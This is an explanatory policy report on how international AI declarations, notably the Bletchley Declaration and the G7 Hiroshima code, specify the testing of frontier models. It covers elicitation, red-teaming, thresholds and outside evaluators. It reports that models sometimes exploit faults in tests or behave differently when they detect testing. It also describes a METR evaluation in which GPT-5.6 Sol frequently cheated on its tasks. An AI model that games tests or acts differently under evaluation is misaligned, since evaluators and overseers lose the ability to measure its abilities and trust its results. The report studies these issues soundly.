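# How International AI Declarations Specify the Evaluation of Frontier Models

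## Declarations, evaluations and what it takes to specify a test

An international declaration on artificial intelligence is a legally non-binding text in which governments, often together with companies, state how they intend to develop or supervise the technology. Since autumn 2023, several of these texts have included promises to test frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. The tests concern abilities that could do serious harm, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or break into computer networks. Most of the texts use words such as "appropriate" instead of specifying which tests are required, who runs them, when, with what access to the model and what follows from the results. The value of such a promise depends on how much force a non-binding text can have and how much there is to specify in a test.

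### Soft law and why states use it

Lawyers call these texts soft law because they state commitments without creating legal obligations. A signatory that breaks a commitment may face political consequences but no legal penalty. Heads of government or ministers usually sign a declaration. A code of conduct lists practices for companies, which governments may write and firms then adopt. Companies can also make their own pledges, as several AI developers have done in safety frameworks, which are public policies on how they test for severe risks and what they do when a model turns out to be dangerous. In practice the categories overlap. Six heads of state or government, the executives of ten companies and several civil-society groups all signed the Paris text of 9 November 2026, according to Sabah's *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle* (2026), a Turkish newspaper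 report.

It also matters whom a text addresses. All 38 OECD members and eight other states signed the OECD's Recommendation on AI. But a company cannot breach it, because it addresses governments, as *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) points out.

Non-binding texts are often vague, but the two properties are separate. *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (Abbott and Snidal, 2000) describes hard law as precise, binding rules that a third party has authority to apply, and soft law as arrangements that are weaker in precision, obligation or delegation to a third party. These three can vary independently. For example, a government could promise, in a text with no legal force, to give its testing institute thirty days with every new model above a stated size, while a statute could require only "adequate" testing and leave the courts to interpret the word. Here, "soft law" means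 any text that is not legally binding, however precise its wording.

The wording of a text does not settle whether it is binding. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found mandatory language in non-binding instruments too. The International Law Commission, the UN body that works on the development of international law, has taken up the general problem. In June 2026, Fife (2026) presented five draft conclusions on "non-legally binding international agreements" on behalf of its drafting committee. According to the ICLRC, a Russian centre for international law, the conclusions are meant to help states tell such agreements from treaties and would not turn one into the other.

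A state that wants others to believe its promise may still choose soft law, the weaker form, partly because it is faster. *Artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy, and the rule of law* (2021), a primer on possible European rules for AI, lists flexibility, adaptability and quick implementation as the advantages of soft law. Treaties are slower. The Council of Europe's convention on AI opened for signature in September 2024 and still bound nobody in March 2026. States also prefer rules they can revise or drop without a formal renegotiation when they do not know whether those rules will suit future technology, and the methods for testing AI models change from year to year. Soft law on AI has accordingly grown much faster than hard law. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) cites one count of more than 600 soft-law programmes and another of more than 1,400 technical standards.

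Such texts can still change what people do. Journalists, legislators and competitors can hold a company to a declaration it has publicly signed. The press also reports who did not sign. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* named Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments as absent from the Paris text. Legislators also borrow from soft law. The EU's AI Act, for example, defines an AI system in terms close to the OECD's. Similarly, many developers' safety frameworks provide for outside testing "where appropriate", and according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) it now also appears in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and in an Illinois bill, SB 315, which requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. A public buyer can write a code of conduct into its purchasing terms, which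 makes it contractually binding on the seller. Declarations also create institutions. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) trace the *International AI Safety Report*, a regular review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, to a mandate from the leaders at Bletchley Park.

Reputation, the most immediate of these effects, depends on outsiders being able to tell whether a promise was kept. They usually cannot when the promise is vague.

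### How a capability evaluation works

A capability evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do. The evaluations discussed here mainly test for dangerous capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes its members' practice in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (April 2025). The running example here, a novice who wants to make a biological weapon, comes from that report.

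The work starts with choosing a risk. Developers and outside experts then build a threat model, an account of who might cause harm with the system, what they want and which obstacles stand in their way. If the experts conclude that a lack of practical laboratory skill stops most novices, evaluators write tasks that test that skill, such as finding the fault in a failed virology procedure, and collect trained professionals' answers for comparison. They have to check that the tasks measure the intended skill and did not appear in the model's training data, since a model that has seen the answers will look more able than it is.

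The next element is elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out the model's full ability. A safety-trained model may refuse questions it could answer, and a poorly written prompt may fail to reveal a skill the model has. Testers therefore try different instructions, add tools, allow more computing time and, in some companies, use a version of the model with most refusals removed. The Forum considers elicitation sufficient when it matches what a realistic adversary could achieve with the resources available to them.

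Elicitation can also make a score too high if testers adjust their prompts on the same questions that produce the final score. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, through which government testing institutes cooperate, recommends splitting the questions into three separate sets: two to five for first experiments, 70 to 80 per cent of the total for tuning, and the remaining 20 to 30 per cent for the reported result. In a test of 200 questions, that might mean four, 150 and 46, and testers would not look at the 46 until they had finished tuning.

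A second language model often scores the answers automatically. According to the guide, evaluators should check its scores against human judgement on a sample, run each question several times because a model's answers vary, and report the margin of error. They should also read transcripts, since models sometimes find the answers online or exploit a fault in the test, and sometimes behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that both problems have become more common and warn that dangerous abilities could therefore go undetected before release.

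A test score means little until someone compares it with a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a stated safeguard, pause or consultation is supposed to follow. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) distinguishes capability thresholds from thresholds for risk itself, and explains that companies prefer capability thresholds because ability is easier to measure than risk. Measuring ability is still not easy. In the virology example, the Frontier Model Forum suggests expert performance as the threshold. If a novice working with the model still falls well short of an expert, that is evidence that the obstacle remains. The Forum calls inferring real-world danger from a test score one of the most challenging parts of the exercise.

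The last step is deciding whether to release the model, add safeguards, test further or hold the model back. The quality of every earlier step depends on elicitation. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper that sets out the same chain from threat model to threshold to test, states that the test can detect a crossed threshold only if elicitation is sufficient. Usually no outsider checks the final decision, and Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for validating, before release, a developer's judgement that a risk is acceptable.

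### Benchmarks, red-teaming, uplift studies and safeguard tests

The word "evaluation" covers exercises that differ greatly in cost and in what they can prove. In industry, "evals" most often means benchmarks, according to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026). A developer that promises to evaluate a model may therefore mean only that it will run benchmarks, the cheapest kind of evaluation.

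An automated benchmark tests a model on a fixed set of questions. It is quick and makes models easy to compare. If a new model scores consistently below an older one that experts judged safe to release, the new one is probably safe too. Benchmarks are weaker evidence of what would happen outside the test, because answering questions about laboratory work is different from helping someone carry it out.

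In red-teaming, people or automated systems try to make the model behave harmfully or to defeat its safeguards, adapting their attacks as they go. This finds failures that a fixed list of questions would miss. But the results depend on who is on the team, how many attempts they get and which tools the model has, and failures may remain even if the team finds none. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) adds that the exercise typically stops once the model produces harmful text, without checking whether that text would let a user do anything they couldn't do with an ordinary web search.

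Human uplift studies address that question. Researchers give one group access to the model and leave a comparison group with ordinary resources, set both the same task, and measure the difference. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compares the possible role of such studies to that of staged drug trials. Uplift studies come closest to measuring actual danger, but they are so expensive that the Frontier Model Forum doubts that developers can run one for every model.

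Safeguard tests measure how hard it is to get past the refusals, filters and monitoring a developer has put around a model. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science treats them as a form of red-teaming, but they measure something different from capability tests. A model's capability and the strength of its safeguards can vary independently. If a model scores low on a capability test with its safeguards on, it may lack the ability or it may have refused to show it.

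Rare failures are particularly hard to detect in safeguard testing. If a model gives dangerous help once in a million requests, a benchmark of 1,000 independent requests would find no failures 99.9 per cent of the time. That is nearly as often as for a model that never gives such help, so the result is almost no evidence of safety. If the model failed once in a hundred requests, the same benchmark would find no failures only about four times in 100,000, so that result would be strong evidence against a failure rate that high. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out the general form of this limit and applies it to eight existing test suites, which were adequate for frequent harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

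### Eight questions for any promise to test

Replacing "appropriate evaluation" with an exact specification requires at least eight choices. No declaration sets them out in this form; they are this report's own standard for assessing the declarations.

1. Which models? A developer escapes the commitment if its model falls outside the definition.
2. Who tests? A company that marks its own work has a commercial interest in the mark.
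3. When? A result that arrives after release, or hours before it, can change very little.
4. For which capabilities? A model may be harmless in biology and dangerous in cyber operations.
5. By what method? The same model can score low under default settings and high after serious elicitation.
6. With what access? Outsiders who see only the public version may mistake a refusal for an inability.
7. What does a result trigger? Without a threshold and a stated consequence, even an alarming score obliges nobody to act.
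8. Who is told? Governments, other developers and the public cannot respond to a danger they have not heard of.

The drafters of these texts had few established practices to draw on. Early in 2026, NIST, the American standards agency, described consistent evaluation practices as "only beginning to emerge" even for benchmarks, the simplest method, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds little consensus about the protocols and scope of outside testing or what should happen with the results.

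Independence and access are closely connected because the company being examined normally decides what the examiner may see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes today's private evaluators as dependent on company goodwill. Most have worked without access to developers' live internal systems, and METR, an independent evaluator, ran the first pilot assessment from inside a company only in March 2026. Disclosure also has limits. In an essay summarised by UK AISI, the British government's testing institute, the Canadian AI Safety Institute argues for openness about aims and methods but would withhold hazardous details such as weapons-related test questions.

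### The example developer

The test case for each text is a hypothetical company that wants to release a frontier model and do as little as it can. The day before release, its own staff run one automated test of the model's knowledge about weapons. No outsider gets access to the model. The company then publishes a single sentence saying the model was "appropriately evaluated".

The company has answered all eight questions, each time in the way that requires the least of it. Its test covers one kind of danger and measures knowledge, which is only part of what a novice would need. One day is too short for serious elicitation, or for adding new safeguards if the score is bad. The company set no threshold beforehand, so no score could have stopped the release. Whether the published sentence is true depends on what "appropriate" requires, a dispute that begins with the Bletchley Declaration. If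 it is true, the company can meet its commitment without changing anything it does.

### The texts and their dates

- Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct: October 2023
- Bletchley Declaration: November 2023
- Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul: May 2024
- Seoul Declaration and Seoul Ministerial Statement: May 2024
- Paris AI Action Summit statement: February 2025
- EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice: July 2025
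- New Delhi AI Impact Summit declaration: February 2026
- Call for Control: autumn 2026
- Paris call for AI safety and security: November 2026

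## The Bletchley Declaration and the meaning of "appropriate" evaluation

On 1 November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union agreed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI at a summit at Bletchley Park. The signatories included the United States and China, and New Zealand joined a year later. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, contains no test, deadline or capability threshold. It uses the word "appropriate" nine times, counting "context-appropriate". Five of these are in the phrases "as appropriate" and "where appropriate", which give signatories discretion. The other four describe human oversight, safety measures, transparency and evaluation metrics.

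### Three clauses on evaluation

Finding out what the governments promised requires reading the declaration clause by clause. Bodansky (2016), writing about the Paris climate agreement, points out that even a treaty can contain provisions that create no obligation, and that whether a provision creates one depends on its phrasing. The same approach works for a text with no legal force, where a "breach" can only mean conduct that a fair reader would find inconsistent with what the signatory said.

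| Passage | Who is to act | The governments' verb | What would count as a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| A "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, "through evaluations, and by other appropriate measures" | Developers of frontier AI | "affirm" | A government denying that developers have this responsibility |
| "context-appropriate transparency and accountability" about plans to deal with harmful capabilities | "all relevant actors" | "encourage" | A government discouraging such openness |
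| "appropriate evaluation metrics, tools for safety testing" | Governments, in their national policies | "our agenda ... will focus on" | A government doing no work on frontier AI risk, though no date marks the failure |

The responsibility clause applies to developers, none of whom signed the declaration, so no signatory would have broken a commitment if a developer did no testing. Still, the clause lists safety testing and evaluations, and the word "other" before "appropriate measures" implies that the drafters counted both as appropriate measures. A company that ran no evaluation could not easily claim to be meeting its responsibility. The clause does not specify how much evaluation would be enough.

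The transparency clause concerns plans to "measure, monitor and mitigate" dangerous capabilities. A developer could do what the governments encouraged by publishing a plan, without ever releasing a result. Judging by the wording, "context-appropriate" probably leaves room to withhold commercial secrets and hazardous details.

Governments describe their own work on evaluation only in the agenda clause, and the same bullet point allows their approaches to "differ based on national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". They use "resolve", the declaration's firmest verb, for cooperation between countries, support for a research network on frontier AI safety, and a continuing global dialogue, but no government resolves to test a model.

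*Silent Revision* (2026), a study of undisclosed changes to AI developers' safety frameworks, offers a strict test of whether these clauses are commitments at all. A sentence counts only if its grammatical subject is the company making the promise and it either uses a verb of commitment, such as "will" or "intend", or describes a current practice. Sentences about other parties' obligations do not count. The test is meant for company documents, but it can be applied to governments fairly easily. The responsibility clause fails because in it governments describe what developers owe. "Encourage" is not on the study's list of verbs. The agenda clause narrowly passes because it uses "will". The study also sorts evaluation commitments into scope, trigger, method, outside involvement, disclosure and consequence. Of these, the agenda clause touches on method and, faintly, disclosure.

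### The chair's statement of 2 November

On the second day, a smaller group discussed testing. It brought together leaders from Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU, and executives from Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google and Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. China took no part. Sandle, Coulter and colleagues at Reuters reported that when journalists asked the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, why, he said it had been right to invite China to some parts of the summit.

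The result was the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a chair's statement, in which the host reports what the participants said. That is a weaker form than a declaration that governments adopt as their own. But the statement answers more of the eight specification questions than the declaration does:

- *When:* before and after deployment.
- *Who tests:* developers have a responsibility to devise and conduct tests, and governments recognise an "increasing role" in seeing that external evaluations happen.
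- *Which models:* for those external evaluations, frontier models developed in the government's own country.
- *Which capabilities:* those that threaten national security or the safety of the population, or that could do significant harm to society.
- *Who is told:* other countries where the developer will deploy the model, when governments can share results "safely, securely and appropriately".

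The statement does not cover testers' access to a model or the consequences of a bad result. Under it, governments would "work towards shared methodologies" and develop shared standards "in due course".

The statement uses noncommittal verbs throughout. Participants "acknowledged" that new models should be rigorously assessed. Governments "plan" to invest in testing, depending on their circumstances, and "will plan to collaborate", which commits them only to planning. No company promises in the statement to hand over a model before release.

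That promise appears instead in the British government's other accounts of the day, which use stronger verbs. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) says that the companies agreed to support "appropriate independent evaluation and testing" of the next iteration of their models, and that countries and companies "agreed to state-led testing" before release. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, called it a "landmark agreement", though he added that it rested on "a series of principles". The UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023) records that ministers told Parliament a week later of a "joint agreement" to test frontier models before and after release.

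These differences affect what the participants can be held to. "External" evaluation could mean testing by a private firm that the developer hires, while "state-led" testing could not. A company that had only acknowledged the importance of assessment could refuse a government institute access without contradicting itself, but one that had agreed to independent evaluation would have to explain a refusal. The most exacting company promise from Bletchley is recorded only in the host's paraphrase.

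Some of those present wanted more than voluntary commitments, which Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said "will not be meaningful without more accountability" (UK government, *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, 2023). Quartz reported that binding regulation was not among the summit's goals. On the same day, the Labour Party, then in opposition, promised to legally require AI companies to submit new models for independent tests before release (UKTN, 2023).

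### What "appropriate" could mean

Neither the declaration nor the chair's statement defines "appropriate". At least four readings are possible. Some have identifiable supporters, though they were mostly writing about other texts.

**The signatory decides.** On this reading, "appropriate" gives discretion to whoever has to act. The five uses of "as appropriate" and "where appropriate" support this reading, as do the references to national circumstances. It also matches how company pledges have worked. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) finds that AI laboratories design their own voluntary commitments, define the risks and select the evaluation criteria. The paper criticizes this arrangement, citing the pledges companies made at the White House in 2023 and in Seoul in 2024, where "as appropriate" appears again.

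Discretion in law is usually narrower than this. Under the UN treaty on economic, social and cultural rights, states must act "by all appropriate means". In *General comment No. 3*, the committee that monitors the treaty accepts that each state must choose its own means. But it adds that the choice will not always be self-evidently right, and that states should explain in their reports why they consider their measures the most appropriate. The committee reserves the "ultimate determination" for itself.

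European data protection law similarly requires organisations that hold personal data to take security measures "appropriate" to the risk. In December 2023, in a case arising from a cyberattack on a Bulgarian public agency, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a leak does not by itself prove that the agency's measures were inappropriate, but that the agency has to prove they were appropriate. According to the case report from ICLR, the law-reporting body for England and Wales, the organisation has some discretion in choosing its measures, and the court reviews that choice against the likelihood and severity of the risks, the state of the art, the cost, and the nature and purpose of the data processing. Courts interpret "reasonable care" in negligence law in much the same way, case by case.

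"Appropriate" can therefore constrain parties in law, even though it is no more precise there than at Bletchley. In both regimes, the party that chose the measure must justify it, and someone else makes the final decision. The Bletchley texts provide for neither. In Abbott and Snidal's terms, they lack delegation to a third party as much as precision.

"Appropriate" evaluation could mean evaluation in proportion to the risk, so that a more dangerous model would need more testing. The declaration gives this reading some support by assigning a "particularly strong" responsibility to those developing "unusually powerful and potentially harmful" systems and by referring to "risk-based policies". Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, made a similar point at the summit when she said that greater AI capability brings greater responsibility. But no one in the sources interprets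 the declaration's use of "appropriate" this way, so this is only a possible reading.

The "appropriate" standard is circular, because a developer has to know how dangerous a model is to decide how much testing it needs, and the tests are supposed to establish that danger. The signatories conceded that frontier capabilities are "not fully understood" and "hard to predict". A developer can partly avoid the problem by starting with limited tests and testing more thoroughly if they raise concern, or by treating a new model as dangerous until evidence shows otherwise. The declaration contains neither rule. It uses "proportionate" only once, alongside "pro-innovation", to describe how governments should regulate, so a company could cite the word to argue for less testing as easily as for more.

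**Current best practice.** On this reading, "appropriate" would mean whatever competent evaluators do at the time. The EU's code of practice for AI developers comes closest to this. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or reducing risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI are on the European Commission's list of signatories, and xAI has accepted the code's safety chapter, but Meta is not on the list. Most of the companies present on 2 November 2023 have therefore accepted this definition for their European obligations.

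A definition from 2025 cannot settle what 28 countries meant by "appropriate" in 2023. The chair's statement is evidence against applying that definition retroactively, because in it governments undertook to "develop best practices in this emerging area", which they would have had little reason to do if existing best practice already gave the word its meaning. In *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration*, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) described evaluation as "nascent" on the day the declaration came out, and found that the safety policies leading companies had published the week before lacked key detail. The best-practice reading could also set the standard too low, because the EU code defines best practice as what developers of such models accept as best, even if they all test too little.

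The signatories may have used "appropriate" as a placeholder for a decision they had not yet taken. There is good evidence for this. The declaration ends by looking forward to another meeting in 2024, and the chair's summary lists ideas that participants deferred to later sessions. Several of these would have replaced "appropriate" with something definite. Participants agreed on the need for common safety standards that are "scientifically measurable". They discussed "gates", meaning that a model would have to be proven safe before release, perhaps once it crossed a capability threshold. They also discussed testing early in a training run and limiting how often a model may fail or surprise its operators. Ó hÉigeartaigh hoped the next summit would settle which standards have to be international and which each country can set for itself. But nobody assigned a body to define "appropriate" or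 set a date for doing so.

The wording does not require choosing one of the four readings, and different readings suit different clauses. "Appropriate evaluation metrics" is an agenda item, so "appropriate" is best read there as a placeholder. "Other appropriate measures" comes with no deadline and no reviewer, which leaves the choice of measures to the developer. Proportionality sets an outer limit on that discretion. The same governments warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and a token check would be hard to defend in good faith as an appropriate response to that.

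### For and against vague wording

Defenders of language like this usually argue that it gets governments to sign. According to *Securing the Future of GenAI* (2024), China's acceptance of the invitation and of the declaration had been "highly uncertain". A text that specified outside access to models, or test methods for weapons-related capabilities, would have given every government a reason to hesitate. Slaughter (2015), a former president of the American Society of International Law, made a similar case for the Paris climate agreement. She wrote that it "falls woefully short" by the standards of a treaty, but considered those shortcomings its greatest strengths as a model for global governance.

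The scientific argument for leaving "appropriate" undefined is stronger. If governments had written a specific benchmark into the declaration in November 2023, it would probably have been obsolete within a year or two. *Convergent Flexibility* (2021), a paper on international law and technological change, argues that efforts to minimise ambiguity can make law harder to apply to new technologies. It distinguishes flexibility that allows interpretations to converge from flexibility that leads to disputes. If evaluators' practices converge over time, "appropriate" could turn out to be the first kind. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) describes the same choice for regulators of frontier AI, who can set broad principles such as "AI systems should be safe and secure" or write specific rules.

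However, there is some unusually good evidence that wording matters even in non-binding texts. The effect of wording is ordinarily hard to isolate, because negotiators save their vaguest language for the tasks they least want to do. When a state fails to do such a task, either the wording or the difficulty of the task could be the cause. *The Language of Compromise in International Agreements* (Linos and Pegram, 2016) avoids this problem by studying the Paris Principles of 1991, a non-binding standard for national human rights institutions. A handful of practitioners wrote the standard in a couple of days and governments adopted it wholesale, so states had almost no chance to weaken the parts they disliked. Its provisions use "shall" for some of an institution's powers and "may" for others.

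Linos and Pegram tracked 22 such provisions in 107 countries. In a later article for Good Authority, a political science site, they explained that the probability of a country adopting a provision rose from 55 to 74 per cent when the wording was firm. It stayed the same or fell when the wording was flexible. Both democracies and authoritarian states followed the firm terms closely, but authoritarian states ignored the flexible ones or did less about them than before. Chile's institution cannot hear individual complaints, and the minister who introduced the law defended the omission by noting that the Paris Principles did not make that power indispensable. Linos and Pegram conclude that specifying a task flexibly may be no better than leaving it out.

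These findings may not fully apply to AI testing, because the study concerns how states design public bodies, while the Bletchley clauses mostly concern what companies do to their own products. The wording also differs, since "may" makes a task optional, while "appropriate" requires something without saying how much. Linos and Pegram do see a similarity, and their article cites the climate agreement's "as appropriate" clause on adaptation planning as an example of wording likely to produce disappointing results. Their results give at least some reason to doubt that vague promises will be even partly kept.

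The two defences also justify less of the vagueness in the Bletchley texts than they seem to. The need for China's signature may explain the declaration's wording, but China was not part of the testing session, where participants used "appropriate" just as freely. The youth of the science is a reason not to prescribe a method, but it doesn't justify leaving open who tests, how long before release they get the model or who receives the results, since none of these depends on knowing the best test. The participants on 2 November specified testing "before and after" deployment while the science was still young, and they could also have specified a period, such as thirty days before, if they had been able to agree on one.

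### One model, three scores

The defence of vagueness is strongest on method, and a 2026 test shows how much "appropriate" leaves open there. METR, the independent evaluator, gives AI models software tasks of varying difficulty, measured by how long each would take a skilled person. Models succeed less often as the tasks get longer, and a model's "50% time horizon" is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon therefore has an even chance of completing a task that would take a skilled person two hours. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) warns against the common mistake of thinking that the model itself works for two hours.

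In June 2026 METR applied the measure to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from OpenAI. The model often cheated, which for METR means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. METR had detected less cheating in every other public model it had tested with the same setup. The result depended on how the evaluators counted those attempts, as METR (2026) reported:

| How METR counted cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
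|---|---|---|
| As failure (METR's standard rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all (attempts discarded) | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range of the tests |

The highest figure, 270 hours, is about 24 times the lowest, 11.3 hours. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the lowest figure puts the model roughly level with an earlier competitor, Claude Opus 4.6, while the highest is nearly seven weeks of full-time human work.

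If the question is whether a model can do the work as instructed, counting a cheating attempt as a failure seems right, because the model has not done the task. But counting only honest successes may understate the danger if the question is what the model could achieve for someone who doesn't care about the rules. Discarding the cheating attempts avoids both judgements, but it left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the interval extends to more than five years of working time.

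Suppose a developer had promised extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 40 hours, a threshold invented for this example. GPT-5.6 Sol would fall below the threshold under METR's standard rule but above it under either alternative. The developer could use the standard rule, report 11.3 hours and call the evaluation appropriate without contradicting the Bletchley texts. A best-practice reading would favor the standard rule, but METR considers none of the three numbers a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. METR still concluded that the model did not reach the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this conclusion on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the general trend in AI capabilities.

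The case also bears on the word "independent" in the promise recorded in the chair's summary. METR had good access, including to a version of the model without its usual guardrails and to the model's raw chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering). But METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the published post. METR reports that it changed no conclusions as a result. It also cautions that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions that relied on non-public information, and that the public should not treat the exercise as formal oversight. As with the scoring rule, it remains an open question whether this was an "appropriate independent evaluation".

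### The example developer at Bletchley

Neither the example developer, which ran a single test just before release, nor its government has breached the declaration. Only governments signed it, and the developer's government affirmed only that developers have a responsibility, which it can still affirm.

Whether the company's model was "appropriately evaluated", as it announced, depends on what "appropriate" means. If developers have full discretion to decide, the claim is true because the company thinks so. If the word means proportionate to risk, the claim is probably false, because one test of weapons knowledge is very little for a frontier model. If it means following current best practice, the claim is also false, because the evaluation made no serious attempt to elicit the model's capabilities. If the word is a placeholder for a standard that has not yet been set, the claim cannot yet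 be judged.

The chair's statement gives critics more grounds for complaint, because the company did no testing after release and no external evaluation took place. But the participants only acknowledged the need for post-release testing, and external evaluation was the responsibility of governments. The company would be in real difficulty only if it had been among those that agreed, in the words of the chair's summary, to "appropriate independent evaluation" of their next models. Even then, it could reply that outside testing was not appropriate in this case, or that the promise covered only the next iteration of its models and had since expired.

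## The G7 Hiroshima code of conduct and its public reports

Two days before the Bletchley summit, the G7 published the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems, which covers testing in far more detail than the Bletchley Declaration. The G7 is a group of seven large advanced economies (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States), and the European Union takes part in its meetings. The code's eleven actions are all voluntary. Since February 2025, developers have been able to answer a questionnaire about how they follow the code, and the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, publishes the answers.

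### Origins in a wider debate

The code began as a broad discussion of generative AI rather than a plan for testing dangerous models. 総務省's *広島ＡＩプロセスについて* (2023), slides from Japan's communications ministry, traces it to the Hiroshima summit of May 2023. Leaders there told their ministers to start talks on generative AI before the end of the year, and suggested governance, intellectual property, transparency, disinformation and responsible use as possible topics.

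By September the ministers had decided that a code for AI developers was urgent. According to the Japanese Cabinet Office (内閣府) summary of their online meeting, *Ｇ７広島AIプロセス 閣僚級会合の概要* (2023), they drew up an outline of principles as the basis for the code. The risks they agreed on included security, safety, privacy, fairness and disinformation. The finished code is just as broad, and evaluation is only part of it, alongside actions such as labelling AI-generated content and protecting personal data.

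### What the code asks of a developer

Three of the eleven actions relate most directly to evaluation. The first is that developers should take appropriate measures throughout development, including before and during deployment, to identify, evaluate and mitigate risks. The second concerns weaknesses and misuse discovered after release. The third is that developers should publish a system's capabilities, limitations, and suitable and unsuitable uses.

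The first action uses "appropriate" where the Bletchley texts do, but the code then specifies that the measures include a variety of internal and independent external tests, combining several methods such as red-teaming. This rules out the loosest reading, in which the developer alone decides what is appropriate. A company that used only one method, or no outside testers, would not be doing what the code describes. The code gives at least a partial answer to most of the eight specification questions.

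| Question | What the code provides | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Which models? | The most advanced AI systems, including foundation models and generative AI | Any measurable cut-off |
| Who tests? | The developer and independent outsiders | How the outsiders are chosen, and how much they do |
| When? | At several points in a system's life, particularly before release | How long before release |
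| For which capabilities? | Help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; offensive cyber operations; control of physical systems and critical infrastructure; self-replication; wider harms to society | Which of these a given developer may skip |
| By what method? | A combination of methods, for example red-teaming | How much elicitation is enough |
| With what access? | Tests in secure environments | Which version of the model outsiders get |
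| What does a result trigger? | Measures to reduce the risks found | Any threshold, or any duty to delay release |
| Who is told? | The public, through a report on each significant new release | How much detail the report needs |

The code's list of capabilities is more specific than anything in the Bletchley Declaration, and it includes self-replication, in which a model copies itself or trains other models. But developers need to consider these risks only "as appropriate", so a company could leave out a category it thought irrelevant to its product. The code also expects companies to publish more than the Declaration did, which encouraged openness only about plans. The G7's transparency reports are supposed to include details of the evaluations and the results of red-teaming.

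The code is weak as a promise because governments wrote it, not the developers it describes. In its passage on risks, organisations "commit" to paying attention to the listed dangers. That sentence has the kind of subject and verb required by the strict test in *Silent Revision*, introduced in the previous section, but a developer makes no promise merely because a government says it has. A company becomes answerable for the code only when it publicly states that it follows the code, and the questionnaire gives it a standard place to do so.

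### The questionnaire and its answers

The G7 set up the reporting framework under Italy's presidency in 2024, and it came into formal use in February 2025. A participating organisation describes its own practices in seven sections, starting with how it identifies and evaluates risks. The questions in that section cover how the organisation tests a system before moving it beyond development, for instance by red-teaming, and whether it brings in independent outside expertise. The other sections cover security, transparency, internal governance, the labelling of AI-generated content, safety research and work on global problems.

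The answers describe an organisation's practices, so they cannot replace the reports on individual models that the code also calls for. A developer may release several models between one set of answers and the next. A reader could not tell from a general statement that the developer runs biological tests before release whether it ran them on a particular model or what that model scored.

Organizations decide whether to participate and how much detail to give. In December 2025 the G7 industry and digital ministers credited the framework with "reinforcing accountability" through "voluntary actions by AI providers" (G7, 2025). They asked the OECD to look into guidance that would help users "easily understand the published reports", which suggests that readers found the reports difficult. The ministers neither asked anyone to check the reports' accuracy nor proposed a minimum standard for an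 acceptable answer.

In September 2025, the OECD published *How are AI developers managing risks?*, an analysis of responses from the 20 organisations that had reported by then. The analysis can show which practices companies claim to follow and how common those claims are, which is useful to a government deciding what it could reasonably require. It cannot establish that companies carried out the tests they reported, such as red-teaming, or that the tests were any good.

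### Version 2.0 and the number of participants

The questionnaire changed on 28 May 2026. The first version asked only for free-text answers, while version 2.0 mixes multiple choice with written answers. It keeps the same sections but changes some of the questions. Japan's communications ministry (総務省) says in its guide for new participants that the aim was to attract a wider range of organisations, including small and medium-sized companies.

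| Date | Participation |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | 19 organisations in the first published round |
| June 2025 | 20 organisations had reported |
| 1 May 2026 | 25 organisations were taking part |
| 28 May 2026 | 57 organisations had said they would take part in version 2.0 |
| 2 October 2026 | 31 organisations' answers to version 2.0 published |

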